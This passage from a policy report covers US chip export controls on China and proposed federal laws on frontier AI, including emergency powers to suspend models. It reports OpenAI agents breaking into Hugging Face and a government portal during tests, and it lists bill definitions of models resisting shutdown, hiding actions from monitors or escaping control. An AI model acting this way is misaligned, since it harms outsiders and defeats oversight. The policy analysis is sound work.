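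Developers can blame a shortage for disappointing results, so these statements deserve some caution. Huawei, by contrast, has reason to play down a shortage. One of its executives said in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. But a year later, Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because demand at home exceeded what it could make (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). That decision is better evidence of a shortage than the developers' statements.

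Chinese developers have three main substitutes for American chips. The most obvious is Chinese chips, which already run popular models and are beginning to train them, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and expects developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Developers who cannot get Western chips can still train on Chinese ones at a higher cost.

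Efficiency is the second substitute. Chip scarcity gives Chinese developers a strong reason to get more out of each chip, and DeepSeek's cheap training run of early 2025 is the best-known result. But when they publish their methods, American laboratories can use them on far more chips. Efficiency therefore helps Chinese developers reach a given ability sooner, but doesn't necessarily help them catch up.

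The last is distillation, and it may matter most. In October, researchers inside DeepSeek estimated that if distillation became impossible, the gap between the best American and Chinese models could grow to about nine months, from between three and six. Chinese researchers say the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. DeepSeek's estimate is an internal guess, but if it is roughly right, protecting American models from distillation could add three months or more to the lead without any change to the chip rules.

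### Self-sufficiency and lost sales

Critics argue that the controls help build the Chinese chip industry they are meant to restrain. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Alibaba now also designs its own chips. Experts interviewed for AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) thought the latest restrictions were reducing access to chips in the short term while giving Beijing another reason to develop its own faster.

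Somala explains how this could work in software, where Huawei is weak but export controls don't hold it back. Nvidia's software is good partly because the best AI companies have spent years finding its faults. If the controls push Chinese laboratories onto Ascend chips, those laboratories will find the faults in Huawei's software, Huawei will fix them, and the better software will attract more users. Somala thinks this process has barely begun, but it is a real drawback of the controls, and later American sales might not undo it.

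The controls also cost American companies money. Nvidia's sales of the H20 fell by $4 billion in a single quarter of 2025. Even so, its revenue from data-centre computing that quarter was $33.8 billion, only 1 percent less than in the previous quarter and 50 percent more than a year before. Huawei expects about a third of that amount from AI chips in all of 2026. Nvidia is also short of memory, so it can probably use much of the memory meant for China's chips in chips for other buyers.

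Jensen Huang, who called the controls a failure in 2025, is again in a position to make that case. Nvidia's board reinstated him as chief executive in November, 11 days after he lost the job, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). The commentary, first published in Fortune, argues more broadly that closing the most visible leak does not fix America's deeper problem of competitiveness.

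Supporters of the controls have a good reply on hardware, which is that Huawei is limited by supply rather than demand. It has more orders than it can fill, but it lacks memory and access to the densest manufacturing processes, and money alone cannot buy the restricted machines. Somala expects TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, to keep fitting about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC through 2030. If Huawei relied only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled ten times as much memory as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, which would cost over $40 billion, it would reach only about 11 percent.

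It is also unclear whether looser controls would keep China dependent on American chips. China's government has turned away chips that Washington licensed, so it will probably keep trying to replace them whatever the Bureau of Industry and Security does.

Refusing to sell finished chips to China gives Huawei customers, but refusing to sell memory and chipmaking equipment limits how many of those customers it can serve. Repeatedly changing the policy on finished chips may be worse than consistently allowing or banning sales, because Chinese buyers learn that they can't rely on Nvidia but still get some of its chips. American policy on the H20 and H200 came close to this.

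The forecasts are also much less certain beyond 2030. Huawei plans by then to stack layers of circuits, which could partly make up for the limits on what its factories can print. Somala calculates that Huawei might make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, under an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory production. That would be 14 to 20 times its output in 2026. Nvidia would probably still be far ahead, but American officials would have much less influence over how China used these chips. Chip controls are easier to defend as a way to gain a few years than as a permanent policy.

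### Whether the delay makes anyone safer

Controls aimed at China do not slow American laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, and thinks Anthropic's is probably growing even faster. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Restrictions on Chinese buyers would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal.

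The delay is most useful against models that anyone can download. A new hacking ability usually appears first in a closed American model and some months later in an open-weight one. AISI treats that gap as time for defenders to prepare.

Software companies have not always used that time well. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each, and a victim only had to click once. Browser makers had months of warning from closed models that such attacks were coming. They could remove much of the danger by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them. If they don't, delaying other countries' models for longer will only postpone the attacks.

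Weaker models are not necessarily safer. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading American models on hacking and biology but refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that testers gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Chip controls give developers no reason to add safeguards. They might even encourage a company that lacks the chips to serve its customers to publish its model's weights so that others can run it, though there is no good evidence of how often this happens.

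A larger lead over China could let American companies slow down and test their models properly, as supporters of the controls sometimes argue, but no law or agreement requires companies to use the lead this way. They also compete with one another. OpenAI will not delay a model just because the United States is ahead of China if it expects Anthropic or Google to release a better one next month. It was reluctant to accept even a 13-day delay for GPT-5.6.

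The controls can have delayed today's Chinese models by at most roughly their current lag behind American ones, assuming Chinese developers would not have pulled ahead without the controls. That lag is about three months on Raschka's measure and perhaps ten on the least favourable one, and some of it is due to money, talent and effort. The Gladstone plan expected its interim stage to last one to three years, so chip controls alone have not gained enough time to complete it.

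## Replacing temporary measures with legislation

Under the Gladstone plan, Congress would take over from the executive branch in about the fourth year. Almost three years after the plan came out, Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. Federal safeguards still rest on presidential orders, voluntary agreements and statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes.

### Why orders and agreements are fragile

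President Trump doomed the BIS reporting rule when he revoked the order behind it, and the next president could revoke Order 14409 too. Companies can leave even sooner, because no law stops a developer from dropping its agreement with CAISI or ignoring the White House accord. A developer that expects a bad result has the most reason to leave. The Congressional Research Service warns that Order 14409 may leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

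The funding also comes from existing budgets. The Treasury, for example, did not specifically request money for the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. A new Treasury secretary could send the staff back to their old jobs without asking Congress.

Courts could also find that the government lacks the authority it claims, since no judge has decided whether access to a model counts as an export. Judges usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute until the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* in 2024. Commerce would now have to persuade a court that its reading of export law is the best one. A ruling against it could do more damage than a change of president, because the ruling would limit later administrations too.

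### How a temporary power becomes permanent

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act of 1976 partly to stop emergency powers from lasting indefinitely. An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end it. But the president who holds the powers also decides whether to renew them, and Congress has mostly skipped its reviews. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades.

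A restriction on AI could last for similar reasons. An official who lifts one takes the blame if something goes wrong, while few people notice the benefits lost when a model stays off the market.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The override would be weak because, since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress can undo an executive decision only by passing a measure that the president can veto. Lifting a restriction that the president supports would therefore take a two-thirds vote in both chambers, or 67 senators if all of them vote. If the power expired on a fixed date instead, 41 senators could usually block its renewal by refusing to end debate.

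Expiry dates can also end measures that are still needed. The main export control statute lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the controls in force for the next 17 years by declaring an emergency and renewing it annually. A law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 during a budget dispute, although few people in Congress wanted to end it.

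A sensible law would limit orders restricting a model to weeks at a time. Duties to report incidents and accept audits can run for several years, because companies need time to comply and Congress needs results to judge. Congress should receive reports before it votes on renewal. A serious incident, or evidence that the law misses dangerous models, should trigger an early review. A short automatic extension would prevent an accidental lapse.

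### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed outside auditors every six months. All but the smallest frontier developers would have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

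The draft contains no emergency power to restrict a model, and CAISI's own testing would remain voluntary. The draft also bars governments from regulating an activity on the basis of information that companies share with CAISI about it. This would encourage companies to be open, but it might stop officials from acting on a danger that a developer had shown them.

Nearly all the frontier provisions would expire three years after enactment, including the section establishing CAISI. Companies would have a year before the first frameworks and audits were due, so these duties would apply for only two years. Congress might have one round of audits to study by the start of the third year and perhaps two by the middle of it, which would be a thin record but far better than the one it has now.

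The draft also protects whistleblowers, including contractors, with no expiry date. But this protection covers only reports of violations of federal law, so there would be fewer violations to report once the other sections expired.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a narrower bill that grew out of the June draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would create an under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department to write the rules and receive incident reports.

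Larger developers would have more duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents. Large developers would also need a safety framework and an annual audit. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess their safeguards continuously. If the assessors found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary.

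The secretary could then suspend the development, release or internal use of the model, but only if the risk involves a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion in property. A provisional order would take effect at once and lapse after 45 days. To continue the restriction, the secretary would have to set out the facts in writing and issue a final order, which would last 90 days. Each renewal would need a new finding. Congress would receive every order within three days and a report twice a year on how the power was used.

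These limits are much better than "until further notice", but provisional orders would get little outside scrutiny. A developer could ask Commerce for a hearing on a provisional order but could not challenge it in court, except on constitutional grounds, until a final order followed. Commerce would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones. The June restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a provisional order of similar length could end before a judge reviewed it or Commerce published it.

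The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could avoid this limit by calling the danger an ordinary security risk and using export law again. As Anthropic describes them, the Amazon findings were a few minor software flaws, which would fall far short of the bill's definition of catastrophe.

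The bill's coverage also has weaknesses. A developer counts as large only if it has both revenue above $50 million and $1 billion in AI spending, so a well-funded laboratory with no revenue would not need a framework or an audit. The under secretary could raise the thresholds, including the computation threshold of 10^26 operations, but could not lower them. If distillation or better algorithms produced dangerous models with less computation, only Congress could extend the law to them.

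The emergency power has no expiry date, and the sponsors' summary mentions none for the act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) to ensure that companies can turn off their models. The bill would initially cover systems developed using more than $100 million of computing power, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in a year. CISA would update these definitions annually, so the cost cutoff is less likely to become obsolete than the one in SB 1047.

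The bill would require companies to report certain incidents within 15 days, but not to test models before release. Incidents include a model interfering with a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, escaping control, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order a shutdown or a milder measure only after an incident occurred.

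The definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing. OpenAI's agents were working on tests when they attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied. That argument seems weak, since Hugging Face was not part of the tests. Congress could easily settle the point by covering any incident that affects an outsider.

Homeland Security would have to report each order to Congress. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, get an answer within five days and go to a federal appeals court. Companies would reach a judge sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, but the orders would have no time limit and the law would not expire. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use such powers, on what, and when. Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill before the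 end of 2026 because of the hacking incidents (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) proposed compulsory government testing in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). According to AGORA's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a programme of standardised and classified tests. Developers that refused to take part could not release their advanced models. The department is a reasonable choice because its national laboratories already have weapons experts and facilities for classified work.

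LegisLetter's *S. 2938* notes that the programme would also have to consider serious harm to labour markets, economic competition and civil liberties. Testers cannot measure these harms in a laboratory the way they can measure hacking ability.

The department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it at least annually. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee in September 2025, and it does not appear to have advanced since.

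### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most restrictive proposal in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason argued in November that the proposal's definitions would criminalise some of today's AI. Enforcing a ban would still require officials to monitor who was training which systems.

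None of the five proposals had become law by 6 December 2026.

| Proposal | Monitoring and testing | Power to restrict models | Who would act | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Incident reports; outside audits every six months | No emergency power | Commerce, mainly CAISI | Three years for most frontier provisions |
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports; annual audits; continuous assessment of the largest developers | Yes, before or after an incident | Commerce | Orders expire after 45 or 90 days; no date for the emergency power |
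| AI Kill Switch Act | Incident reports; no required testing | Yes, after an incident | Homeland Security, through CISA | None |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Compulsory government testing | Yes, if a developer refuses to take part | Energy | Seven years unless renewed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Enforcement would depend on monitoring | Ban and pause | A new department | None reported |

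### The administration's legislative framework

On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations to Congress on AI. Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* describes the framework's seven pillars, which include copyright and electricity for data centres. The framework asks Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", which would leave regulation to existing agencies.

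It makes sense to prefer existing agencies because they have staff and know their industries, while a new regulator might spend its first year hiring. But their legal authority may not cover AI development. The energy and banking regulators can supervise how a utility or a bank uses AI, but neither has clear authority over a developer training a model for its own use.

The bills differ in how well they fit the framework. The Kill Switch and Risk Evaluation acts would use existing departments, and the June draft builds on CAISI. The FRONTIER Act is borderline because its under secretary would be a new rulemaker within an existing department. Sanders and Casar's proposed new department plainly conflicts with the framework.

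The framework also predates the announcement of Mythos Preview in April and the summer's hacking incidents. The administration has since restricted one company's models and asked another to delay its own, so the framework's recommendations no longer fully match the administration's actions.

### Overriding state laws

Federal pre-emption means that a federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Under the March framework, Congress would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and bar states from regulating AI development. States would keep their zoning powers, their general police powers and control over their own use of AI. Developers would then follow one set of rules, and national security officials would not have to work around several state systems.

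Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the draft's freeze on state laws, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Much of the problem is that the June draft would end existing duties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act before their replacements took effect. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, states would have to stop enforcing their laws on model development that day. CAISI would have until 28 August to open a channel for incident reports, and companies would have until 1 March 2028 to publish frameworks and hire auditors. If an OpenAI agent broke into another government portal in April 2027, there might be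 no state or federal law requiring a report.

The FRONTIER Act would override fewer state laws: only those on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, and not, for example, those that protect children. But its override would also take effect immediately, while large developers would have a year to produce their frameworks. The override would apply to every AI developer, including those whose models fall below the federal compute threshold. A small firm with a dangerous distilled model could therefore escape both the federal duties and the state duties that the act overrides.

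Federal law could still be an improvement once it took effect. The FRONTIER Act counts any theft of a frontier model's weights as an incident, whereas California's law counts a theft only if it results in death or injury. The Act also counts a loss of control that causes no physical harm, so it would probably cover the Hugging Face breach.

Congress could avoid the gap by ending each state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect, and by letting states act again if the federal duty expires. The June draft would already let states act again, because its override of state laws would end on the same day as its federal duties. Companies that want a single national standard would therefore have a reason to support renewing the federal duties along with the override.

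### The main positions

The administration prefers voluntary cooperation, and its best argument is that the government does not yet know what to require. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the evaluations and audits in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law depend on methods nobody has developed. That is a better reason to have an agency develop and update the tests than to let companies skip them.

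Supporters of statutory testing, such as Hawley and Blumenthal, can answer that a voluntary system is most likely to miss the models the government most needs to test. A careful company will probably submit its model without being required to, but one that is short of money or suspects a problem may not.

Licensing goes further, because a developer must get permission before it builds or releases a model. The Gladstone plan favoured this for the most capable systems. The strongest argument from supporters of licensing is that nobody can recall published weights, so a shutdown order may come too late. But a licensing office could favour companies with political connections, and delays would most hurt developers without the money to wait.

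Supporters of a ban argue that testing and licensing can work only if a safe version of superintelligence exists and officials could recognise it. If neither is true, they say, the only reliable protection is not to build it. But an American ban would not bind China, and legislators would have to define the forbidden systems without outlawing useful ones.

Statutory testing with a short, reviewable emergency power seems the best starting point of the four options. It would show officials what the models can do, and Congress could later add licensing for models whose weights a developer wants to publish. The case for it depends on whether tests can reveal the main dangers, which is much more plausible for hacking than for loss of control.

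### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November 2026. Reuters reported that investors worried the result would slow the construction of data centres. The more immediate effect for AI safeguards is that all bills Congress has not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The majority party in each chamber chooses the committee chairs, who largely decide which bills get a hearing. The Democratic gains should therefore help proposals for binding duties and make a broad override of state laws harder to pass. The gains may also help critics of superintelligence. Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress, and in early December Sanders again called for a pause.

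President Trump can still veto legislation after the elections, until January 2029, and under his framework federal law would override state laws, a change many Democrats oppose. A compromise would probably have to give companies some protection from state rules in exchange for federal duties they cannot abandon. The FRONTIER Act attempts roughly that exchange and has sponsors from both parties, so a revised version may have the best chance of passing.
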